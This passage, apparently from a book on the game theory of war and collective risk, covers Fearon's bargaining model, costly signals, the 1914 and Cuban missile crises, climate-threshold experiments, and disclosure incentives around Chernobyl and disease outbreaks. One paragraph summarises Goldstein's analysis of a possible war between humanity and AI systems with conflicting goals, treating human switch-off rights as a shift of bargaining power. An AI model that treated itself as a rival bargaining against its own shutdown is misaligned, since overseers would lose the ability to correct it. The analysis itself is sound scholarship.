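The defender makes one final offer, and the challenger accepts if it would do no better by fighting. Every challenger accepts an offer of 70, which leaves the defender with 30. A weak challenger also accepts 30, which leaves the defender with 70, but a strong one rejects it and fights, which is worth only 10 to the defender. If *s* is the probability that the challenger is strong, offering 30 is worth 70(1 − *s*) + 10*s*, or 70 − 60*s*. This is more than the 30 the defender keeps by offering 70 whenever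 *s* is below 2/3.

A defender who thinks the two types equally likely will therefore offer 30 and accept an even chance of war. This choice is rational, because the low offer is worth 40 to the defender on average and the safe one only 30. But if the challenger is strong, the war destroys 20 that the two sides could have shared.

Hidden resolve has the same effect as hidden strength, so bargaining can fail even without the disagreement about strength that Blainey describes. Suppose both sides know that each has an even chance of winning, but only the challenger knows whether its cost of war is 10 or 40, which depends on how much it cares about the territory. It will settle for 40 if it is determined and for 10 if it is reluctant. If the defender thinks the chance of a determined challenger is below 0.6, it does better to offer 10, and a determined challenger will then fight.

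The model explains why war is possible but does not predict which disputes will end in war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, an observer with just the defender's information can say only that war has a probability of one half.

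### Why the defender ignores claims of strength

A strong challenger cannot get a better offer just by saying that it is strong. If the defender gave 70 to everyone who said so, a weak challenger would say it too and get 70 instead of 30. The defender therefore learns nothing from the claim and makes the same offer as before. Fearon proves that free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand does not choose it at random. Talk could help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race because some types wanted above all to match their rival's action, whereas every challenger here wants the larger offer.

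A costly signal is an act whose drawbacks a strong challenger would accept and a weak one would not. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would damage a leader's standing at home if they proved false.

Suppose that a defender who knows the challenger's type splits the savings from peace with it, so that a strong challenger gets 80 and a weak one 40. Being recognised as strong gives a strong challenger only 10 more than fighting would, but passing for strong would give a weak one 40 more than being recognised as weak. Even an expensive parade fails as a signal of strength if it costs both types the same, because a weak challenger would pay any price that a strong one would.

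Mobilising troops can separate strong challengers from weak ones if it carries a risk of war, since a weak challenger has more to fear from war. Let *r* be the probability that mobilisation leads to war. A weak challenger that mobilises expects 30*r* + 80(1 − *r*), which falls to 40 when *r* is 0.8. At that risk, a strong challenger expects 72, slightly more than the 70 it would get by fighting. In this example, a step can prove that the challenger is strong only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of starting a war.

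Costly signals can therefore make war more likely than it would be without them. If challengers could not send such signals and the defender were 70 percent sure that the challenger was strong, the defender would offer 70 to every challenger and there would be no war. If the defender instead gives good terms only to challengers that mobilise, every strong challenger mobilises, and war breaks out 56 percent of the time.

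### Strength kept secret

Some governments hide their strength instead of exaggerating it. Suppose a weak challenger acquires a secret weapon that doubles its chance of winning to 0.8. The defender doesn't know about the weapon, so it still offers 30. The challenger would have accepted this before but now prefers to fight. Because the weapon is secret, it doesn't make the defender more cautious, and a dispute that would have been settled ends in war.

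Revealing the weapon might have secured a better offer, but it might also have helped the defender prepare against it. Fearon thinks Japan faced this choice before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and Japan would have reduced its chance of victory by explaining how it planned to win. According to Fearon, nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had too.

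### July 1914

Fearon also uses hidden resolve to explain part of the crisis that led to the First World War. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and on 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight.

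The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor to the British public or to the Social Democrats at home, so he avoided asking directly what Britain would do and pretended to support Sir Edward Grey's proposal for a conference. Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

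This account is most convincing if German leaders would have backed down had they known Britain would fight. Historians disagree about whether they would have. Fritz Fischer and his school argue that Germany wanted the war, and other scholars think Germany meant to stop Russia before it grew stronger. If either view is right, an earlier British warning might have made little difference. Fearon's puzzle would still remain, because even a government that wants the gains from a war should prefer to get them without fighting.

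### The Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly moving nuclear missiles to Cuba. According to the Nuclear Museum, it sent 41,902 soldiers before the crisis began, most of them in civilian clothes and posing as "agricultural specialists". The Arms Control Association recounts that Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, told the Americans that there were and would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, President John F. Kennedy learned that his government had photographs of the launch sites.

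The Soviet Union planned for the United States to discover the missiles only when it was too late to stop them. Secrecy would protect the missiles while they were vulnerable, and once Washington knew about them, they could deter an American attack. The photographs upset this plan. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and assembled forces for an invasion. In the bargaining model, these were costly signals. They were visible in Moscow and raised the risk of war, so they were better evidence of American resolve than a protest would have been.

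#### The warheads Washington did not know of

The Soviet force also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invading army. Documents published by the National Security Archive list 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Kennedy's advisers had not imagined that such weapons might be in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense in 1962, and other American experts said they learned of them only decades later, from Soviet participants. The Los Angeles Times (1992) noted that some intelligence reports had mentioned such weapons at the time, but they evidently did not shape the advice Kennedy received.

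The 98 warheads thus could not deter the American commanders, who recommended an invasion without allowing for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* judges that an invasion would most likely have led Soviet forces to use the warheads against the landing troops and the American base at Guantanamo. That judgment may be too confident about what commanders would have done under attack. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes a Soviet commander in Cuba, Beloborodov, as saying that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". But even a moderate chance of nuclear retaliation would have made an invasion far more dangerous than the Americans thought.

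#### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines were also on their way to Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes.

On 24 October, the Navy set out a procedure for making submarines surface. Its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them was to surface heading east. The State Department sent the instructions to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received them. The American crews could therefore believe they were using an agreed signal, while the Soviet crews might take the explosions for an attack. Capt. John Peterson, who took part in the hunt, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the Soviet sailors.

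On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In a 1997 talk, he described low-flying aircraft, dazzling searchlights and gunfire past the submarine, which shocked and blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, Savitsky thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and calmed the captain, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

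The evidence for the order is weaker than this version suggests. The National Security Archive notes that Ketov and three officers from B-59 who gave similar accounts had not witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov had, but in his talk he avoided both the torpedo and his own part in the events. He said only that the captain could have dived by instinct, believing he was under attack. Savitsky's confusion and his possession of a nuclear weapon are well established, but how close he came to using it is less certain. The blockade had demonstrated American resolve partly by creating dangers like this one, although nobody in Washington knew that this danger was nuclear.

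#### The private channel

On 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a private letter suggesting that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A public letter the next day also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell which letter was the real offer.

As the National Security Archive describes, Kennedy sent a formal letter accepting the terms of the first Soviet letter and had his brother Robert privately assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the Jupiter missiles. Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy told him that an American plane had just been shot down over Cuba and that the military was pressing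 the president to shoot back. The blockade and the preparations for an invasion made this warning easier to believe.

According to the copy of the cable published by the National Security Archive, he said that removing the missiles from Turkey would take four or five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public. He warned that an immediate announcement would tear NATO apart. Secrecy made the concession less damaging for Kennedy and so widened the range of settlements he could accept. Unlike the secret of the warheads in Cuba, this one could influence the rival's choice because the rival knew it.

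Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, but a secret promise is hard to enforce. When he put the understanding about Turkey in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned it and asked to keep the exchange oral, according to a summary of *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962). In the telegram itself, Dobrynin reported that the president confirmed the understanding, but without any mention of a connection to Cuba. The United States did remove the Jupiters in the spring of 1963, a few months before the two governments opened their hotline.

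The 28 October agreement covered only weapons that could reach the United States, so the short-range warheads stayed in Cuba until 1 December. Kennedy's ignorance of them had made an invasion look safer than it was. It may also have made the settlement easier, because he did not have to demand their removal.

Outsiders learned much of this only decades later. Awesome Stories, quoting the historian Philip Nash, reports that Kennedy's adviser Ted Sorensen revealed in 1989 that the missile trade had been explicit and that he had cut it from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*. The short-range warheads became public knowledge in the early 1990s, and the B-59 story in 1995. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a publication on Cold War history, criticizes political scientists for having applied their models without rigorous evidence. Anyone who modelled the crisis in 1980 would have lacked facts that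 change what each side had to lose.

### When nothing is hidden

Wars can also begin when both sides know everything relevant. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which some deal would suit both sides but at least one would later have reason to break it.

A shift in power can create this problem. Suppose a territory is worth 100 in each of two years, and a war this year decides who holds it for both. The defender has a 0.8 chance of winning this year but only a 0.2 chance next year, and would lose 10 from the fighting in either year. War now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10, or 150, to the defender. War next year would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, so the challenger could then demand all but 10 of the territory's value. Even if the challenger lets the defender keep everything this year, waiting is worth only 110, so the defender attacks.

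The challenger expects only 30 from this war. It would rather let the defender keep everything now and promise it 55 next year, which would leave 155 for the defender and 45 for itself. Both would be better off, but nothing would force the challenger to keep its promise once it is strong. The defender attacks now because it expects peace on bad terms next year, not because it expects to be attacked then.

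The defender would keep the peace if the shift were smaller. If its chance next year were 0.7, for example, it could count on 60 that year and 160 altogether. A rising state may therefore gain by limiting its own growth or handing over some sources of its strength.

A first-strike advantage can also undermine a deal. Suppose the challenger wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.4 if the defender does. The challenger then needs at least 55 to refrain from attacking and the defender at least 50, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thought they more often narrow the range of workable settlements. He also thought it far-fetched that two states in a pure stag hunt would fail to coordinate, since they could simply talk. The e-mail game and the models of private doubt give reasons talking may not be enough, but people in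 experiments often coordinate better than those models predict.

Hidden information and commitment problems can occur together. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies both to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems that have human-level power and conflicting goals. The two sides could easily disagree about their chances of winning, because tests of AI capabilities do not translate into odds of victory and humans and AI systems have never fought a war. AI capabilities may also grow quickly and unevenly, so humans would have little reason to trust a bargain with a rival that would soon be stronger. Even an agreement to let humans switch the systems off would shift power between the parties. Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on their growth. The argument depends on the balance of power staying within a certain range, because the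 model explains little about a conflict that one side could win with almost no losses.

### Laboratory tests

These explanations are hard to test cleanly against history because every crisis involves private information that historians cannot fully recover. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) therefore had people bargain for money in the laboratory. Players could settle or go to war, and the balance of power shifted during the game. The rules enforced offers under some conditions but let a player go back on them after the shift under others. Quek also compared games with and without private information.

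Conflict rose sharply when nothing enforced the offers, but private information made no significant difference. This supports Fearon's commitment explanation, but it is weaker evidence against his private information explanation. Power was shifting in the games Quek compared, so the result may not apply to a dispute like the main example, where the balance of power is stable but hidden. The players also risked dollars rather than lives, although the theory depends on the payoffs' relative size, not their absolute size.

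*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) reports a wider set of experiments. Three ways of enforcing agreements all reduced conflict, but the results for costly signals were mixed. When players could pay to send a threat, senders behaved broadly as the theory predicts, but receivers did not. A government may therefore send a costly signal of its resolve and still fail to convince its rival.

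## Not knowing where the threshold of disaster lies

For some dangers, nobody knows where the threshold of disaster lies. Scientists cannot say exactly how much carbon dioxide would make the polar ice sheets collapse, how few tuna are too few for a stock to recover, or how much debris in low orbit would start a chain of collisions that makes the orbit unusable. Unlike hidden strength, aims or resolve, which somebody always knows, this uncertainty is shared, so it is not an information asymmetry. These cases test how far common knowledge of a danger can hold people back when nobody knows where it begins.

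In the restraint game, shared uncertainty about the chance of disaster made no difference as long as the average chance stayed the same. But shared uncertainty about where disaster begins can matter a great deal, because it changes what a single actor gains by cheating.

### How a known threshold changes the game

The economist Scott Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, models countries that cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Let *q* be one country's cuts, *Q* the total cuts of all countries, and *T* the total that would avoid a catastrophe. Each country's payoff is

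- *bQ* − *cq*²/2 if *Q* is at least *T*;
- *bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *X* if *Q* is less than *T*.

Here *b* is what each country gains from every unit that any country cuts, since slower warming helps them all. The number *c* determines how fast a country's own costs rise, and *X* is what each country loses in a catastrophe.

One of Barrett's examples has twenty countries, with *b* and *c* both equal to 1. Without a threshold, a country acting alone would cut one unit, because further cuts would cost it more than it gained from them. If all twenty cut 20 units instead, each country's payoff would rise from 19.5 to 200. But each would then do better to go back to one unit, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

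Now suppose everyone knows that each of the twenty countries will lose 500 to a catastrophe unless their cuts total at least 600. If each cuts 30 units, each gets 150. A country that cut 29 instead would save 28.5 but lose 500. If it cheated, it would do best to cut only one unit, but it would then get just 70.5. Cutting 30 units each is therefore an equilibrium, and Barrett describes the threat of catastrophe as nature enforcing the agreement. Cutting one unit each is also an equilibrium, because no country would find it worthwhile to make up the shortfall alone. The known threshold thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a treaty only has to get countries to expect the better equilibrium.

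This works only if the loss is large. Avoiding the catastrophe is worth the cost to the countries as a group once *X* reaches 50, but a country can still gain by cheating until *X* reaches 420.5. Between those figures, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 700, the average is still 600. Total cuts of 700, or 35 per country, would make everyone safe and are still the best joint plan. But a country that cut 34 instead of 35 would raise the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 200.

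| | Threshold known to be 600 | Threshold anywhere from 500 to 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint plan, cuts per country | 30 | 35 |
| Payoff to each if all follow it | 150 | 87.5 |
| What a country saves by cutting one unit less | 28.5 | 33.5 |
| What it loses on average by doing so | 500 | 2.5 |

Every country has the same reason to cut less, so they all cut one unit, and the catastrophe is certain. Barrett concludes that uncertainty about the threshold can lead countries to make smaller cuts even as it makes them want larger ones.

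The larger the loss from catastrophe, the more uncertainty about the threshold an agreement can withstand. If the threshold lies between 590 and 610, each country must cut 30.5 units to make everyone safe. The last bit of that cut costs 29.5 per unit after its other benefits, and each unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/20, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is at least 590. If the threshold lies between 500 and 700, the loss must be at least 6,800. Barrett's table has much higher figures, 8,703 and 11,560, but under the payoffs he defines, no country could gain by cheating alone once the loss exceeded the lower figures. Slight uncertainty is therefore less destructive than his table implies, though with a loss of 500, a range of just 20 units is still enough to undo the agreement.

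Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If a catastrophe is equally likely to cost 200 or 800, a country that causes one expects to lose 500, so it still makes its cuts. This assumes that countries care only about averages and that the loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that, under some assumptions about extreme catastrophes, the expected gain from reducing emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that each country would then make drastic cuts whatever the others did, and nobody would need a treaty.

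### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports the standard experiment on reaching a known threshold. Students played in groups of six. Each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Only five of the ten groups that played with these stakes reached the target.

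If all six players give €2 every round, each ends up with €20 for certain, compared with an average of €4 if nobody gives anything. To see why groups might still fail, we can reduce the game to a single choice between giving €20 and giving nothing. A player who gives ends up with €20 if the other five also give, and with €2 on average if any of them does not. A player who gives nothing gets €4 on average either way. Giving is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 1/9 chance that all five others will give. If the five decide independently, each must be about 64 percent likely to give for the chance to be that high. The agreement becomes harder to trust as the number of players whose help is essential grows. With nineteen others and the same payoffs, each would have to be about 89 percent likely to give.

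Barrett blames the failures mainly on the ban on communication, and shows how a treaty could have solved the problem. All six players sign, and each pays €20. If one withdraws, the other five cut their total payment to €84, leaving the fund €36 short. The player who withdrew can either pay the €36 and keep €4, or refuse and keep €4 on average. Staying in would have left that player with €20, so nobody withdraws. The threat might fail, however, because a player who has withdrawn does no worse on average by refusing to pay, and the five who paid would then probably lose the rest of their money.

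Even non-binding promises seem to help when the threshold is certain. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, a computer made three members of each group pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left the second three richer. When the players then made their own choices without communicating, the richer three still paid much less. Far more groups avoided the loss in another version, where players could announce how much they intended to give by the end. The richer players signalled that they would make up for their small early payments, and the poorer ones believed them.

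*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results. It helped the more cooperative players keep giving when their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

### How narrow the uncertainty must be

The next experiments made the threshold uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. Their 2012 experiment had already supported the theory's main prediction that uncertainty about the loss would do little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold would make it collapse.

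In the 2014 experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Each player also received a separate €20, so nobody could lose money overall. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and each pledged an individual contribution. Everyone saw these figures and knew that they were not binding.

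Buying one fewer of the expensive chips saves a player €0.95. It also adds 1/*n* to the chance of losing €15 if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of *n* chips. Once a group has a plan that makes everyone safe, a player can therefore expect to gain by cheating if the range is wider than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Ten groups played each of five versions of the game.

| Threshold | Average loss from buying one chip fewer | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
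|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed where the theory predicted. In the second version, the six groups that fell short of full safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss, and the difference from the first version was not statistically significant. In the third, every group suffered the loss. Ten groups per version are too few to locate the turning point exactly, but the results clearly differed between the two narrow versions and the three wide ones.

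Many students in the wide versions bought the ten cheap chips, although the theory predicted they would buy none. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, a group that bought only those chips would finish with €20 each, compared with €30 each if it bought every chip.

Pledges became unreliable where cooperation failed. In a questionnaire, players in the narrow versions mostly said they had pledged what they meant to give, while players in the wide versions said they had mainly wanted to get others to give more. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, cheap talk was informative only when the speakers' interests made it believable.

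All these players knew the odds, but governments usually do not. Economists call this ambiguity. In *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), Dannenberg and colleagues compared known and unknown odds in a game like Milinski's. Groups gave an average of €121 when they knew the threshold was €120, and €101 when it was equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €240. Not knowing the odds made the problem worse, but groups coped better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

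Misjudgement may also make matters worse. In experiments on sharing a resource such as a fishery, people who are less certain of its size are more likely to overestimate it and take too much. But the chip experiment shows that cooperation can collapse without this error, because each player could calculate that they would gain more by cheating. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups still cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none.

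### Early warnings

If narrower uncertainty restores cooperation, research that locates a threshold might too. But a real warning would reach governments that had already spent years making small cuts and watching others do the same. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether groups could recover from such a start. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six, with $40 each. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Before round six, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed.

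| Threshold, as players knew it from round six | Predicted total if each player acts alone | Average total given |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 (known from the start) | $120 | $119 |
| $0 to $240 (no warning) | $11 | $101 |
| $84 to $156 (wide warning) | $99 | $109 |
| $108 to $132 (narrow warning) | $125 | $124 |

After the narrow warning, groups gave significantly more than groups that had received no warning, while the wide warning made no significant difference. But a total of $124 gives a group only about a two-thirds chance of being safe when the threshold lies between $108 and $132. Chance may also explain part of the higher total after the narrow warning, because in the first five rounds, before the warning, these groups had already given as much as those that knew the threshold. The experiment supports the idea that precise warnings help, but it does not show that groups can easily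 recover from a bad start.

Natural warnings may be less precise than this. Some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and researchers hope to use this slowdown as a signal. Barrett notes that the method can miss some thresholds and predict others that do not exist. It also works only when the threshold is close, by which time rapid cuts would be very expensive or too late.

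Harm along the way may not be an effective warning either. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate*, some groups faced smaller costly events before the final target and could avoid these events by giving enough. Many suffered the losses, but the groups facing these events reached the final target no more often than those that faced none.

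### When some players know more than others

Uncertainty about a threshold becomes an information asymmetry when only some actors have studied the danger. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) created this situation for pairs of players. Each player had 10 units of money and could pay 0, 5 or 10 towards a joint project. The project needed a total of 10 or 20, with equal probability. If the payments reached the required total, each player received 15; if not, they lost what they had paid.

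If both players knew that the project needed 20, they would be in an assurance game, in which each ends up with 15 if both pay in full and 10 if neither pays. Not knowing the threshold brings back the temptation to cheat. Two players who pay in full still end up with 15 each, but a player who pays nothing while the other pays in full keeps 10 and also receives the 15 half the time, for an average of 17.5.

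In two of the three versions, players could buy a private clue to the threshold that was right 90 percent of the time. Even when the clue indicates a threshold of 20, paying in full is the better choice only if the player is at least about 63 percent sure that the other would also pay in full at that threshold. A clue is therefore of limited use to a player who doesn't know whether the other has one.

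The project succeeded 27 percent of the time when nobody could buy clues, and 39 percent when players could buy them secretly. All of this improvement came from players who bought clues. In the third version, each player could see whether the other had bought a clue, but not what it said, and the success rate rose to 50 percent. When both players had bought a clue, they succeeded 69 percent of the time if they could see each other's purchase and 54 percent if they could not. Players paid more when they saw that the other had bought a clue, and less when they saw that the other had not.

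Players who saw each other's choices were not significantly more likely to buy clues. The benefit came mainly from what players inferred about each other. Similarly, in the example based on Aumann's partitions, East could have shown restraint if it had watched West receive the evidence. Rivals who cannot share secret research on a danger might therefore benefit from letting each other see that they are doing the research. However, the experiment had only two players, and both wanted the project to succeed.

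The opportunity to learn more does not always help. Stangenberg and Xu describe a 2024 experiment by Deb and colleagues in which groups of four could seek information about an uncertain threshold to avoid a loss. Players contributed less, partly because they did not adjust their beliefs properly to what they learned, and partly because group members faced different risks. The contrast between the two experiments may be due to group size, the unequal risks or the threat of a loss, but they are not enough to determine which. A 2022 study by Deutchman and colleagues isolated the role of common knowledge by keeping the threshold certain and varying what players knew about each other's knowledge of it. It adds to the evidence that common knowledge often helps groups coordinate.

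### From student groups to governments

Experiments in which students play for €20 or €30 can test whether an incentive changes behaviour when everyone understands the rules and the loss comes within the hour, but not how deeply governments will cut emissions. The losses governments face can take centuries. Melting of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, could raise sea levels by 2 to 7 metres over three hundred to more than a thousand years. Governments also differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, and they answer to voters who may want other countries to do more. Most of these differences should make cooperation harder than in the laboratory, but governments also negotiate for decades and can punish each other in ways the students could not.

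Climate negotiators have tried to set a threshold by agreement. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" without saying where danger began. At Copenhagen in 2009, they settled on a temperature rise of 2°C. A year later in Cancun, they were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists have not identified 2°C as the threshold. One well-known estimate puts the danger point for the ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere has already passed the lower figure.

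The 2°C target is common knowledge among governments, but they have no reason to think that disaster begins exactly there. A government that does slightly less than its share therefore has little reason to fear that it will trigger disaster by crossing the target. A public target can coordinate expectations about what countries should do, but it cannot create the threat of sudden loss that kept the students from doing less than their share when they knew the threshold.

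Hurlstone and colleagues see a parallel between the experiments and the Paris Agreement. Groups with an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged, and countries have pledged less than is needed to meet their common goal. This resemblance is weak evidence that uncertainty about the threshold caused the shortfall in countries' pledges, because countries in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no threshold might behave the same way.

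Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would solve the problem if it were certain to cause a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases. He seriously recommends looking for agreements that work wherever the threshold lies. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Countries could see in advance what they would lose by staying out, although nobody could tell them how much more damage the ozone layer or the climate could withstand.

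## Dangers that some people know of and do not make public

Sometimes a person has evidence of a danger, but it never reaches the people who would have to act together. An engineer may have seen a test go wrong, or a doctor may have seen an unusual pneumonia. This differs from the danger to the ice sheets, because nobody can yet tell governments how much warming they can withstand. Those who have the evidence may conceal it. Or nearly everyone may already be worried, and each may keep quiet because they think the others are not.

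### Why silence should give bad news away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theoretical reason to expect concealment to fail. Suppose five countries face a 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent risk of a dangerous outbreak. Each knows its own risk and can prove it at no cost by letting in an auditor. Their trading partners restrict trade more when they see a greater risk, and they assume that any silent country has the average risk of all the silent ones.

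If all five stay silent, their partners treat each as a 30 percent risk. The two safest countries therefore do better to prove their figures through an audit. The other three average 40 percent, so the 30 percent country now wants an audit too. That raises the average to 45 percent, and the 40 percent country follows. Only the most dangerous country is still silent, so its partners can identify it. Economists call this process unravelling.

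Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, apply the argument to disease and stress that it works only if countries can prove their claims. A country can easily fake negative test results, so without a credible auditor all five would claim to be safe and their partners would learn nothing.

Proof must also impose little burden. Suppose an audit is as bad for a country as 12 extra points of perceived risk. The two safest countries still choose to be audited. But the 30 percent country stays silent, along with the two riskiest, because an audit would lower its perceived risk by only 10 points, from 40 percent to 30.

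To infer danger from silence, outsiders must also know that the evidence exists. Suppose there is an even chance that a country has never measured its risk and has nothing to show an auditor. A silent country may then have nothing to hide, and partners estimate its risk at about 34 percent. Countries that know their risk is 40 or 50 percent can stay silent, because partners cannot tell them apart from countries that know nothing. Even when evidence is sure to exist, people have to ask why they are not hearing it, which the trusting citizens in Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model of propaganda would not do.

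### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Operators shut down this type of reactor, a Soviet design called the RBMK, by lowering rods that absorb neutrons and so stop the chain reaction. But most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power there.

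Engineers discovered this effect in late 1983 while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants, promised design changes and said he would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. He did not make the changes, and the limit never came into force. Apparently many people thought that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. On the night of the accident, the operators had raised almost all the rods.

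The operators had a rule to keep at least a minimum number of control rods' worth of absorption in the core. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that breaking it made the reactor unstable. The computer that calculated how many rods' worth were present was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes. The organisations that ran the plants did not share information about the causes of accidents, so the staff also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which some experts consider a precursor.

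This was only partly concealment, since the warning about the rods did go out. But the circular changed neither the equipment nor the operating rules, so the operators had nothing to act on. They also had little reason to find the silence suspicious if they had never heard of the 1983 tests.

It is less clear how much difference the knowledge would have made. The IAEA advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the surge, though they think the descending rods probably played a decisive part. They still blame the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot. A Soviet commission concluded that the remedies proposed after the 1983 tests might have prevented the accident.

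The flaw stayed hidden from foreign experts for some time after the explosion. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists put nearly all the blame on the operators and did not mention the rods. The agency's advisers found this account plausible and did not look for another. Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the surge from the Soviet data, looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders discovered the omission because they could check the Soviet account against physics. They can rarely make such a check when a government says it has found no disease.

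### When a report costs more than it saves

In 1991, Peru reported an outbreak of cholera. Its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic itself cost. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model of this kind of choice, a country decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks and, if it finds one, whether to report it. Reporting brings medical help from the World Health Organization (WHO), which makes the outbreak less likely to become an epidemic, but it also leads trading partners to restrict trade and travel to protect themselves.

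Let *L* be what an epidemic would cost the country, *u* the chance of one without help, and *h* the chance with help. Let *S* be the cost of the restrictions that follow a report, and *R* the cost of any that the country suffers while it says nothing. The country reports if

*S* − *R* ≤ (*u* − *h*) × *L*.

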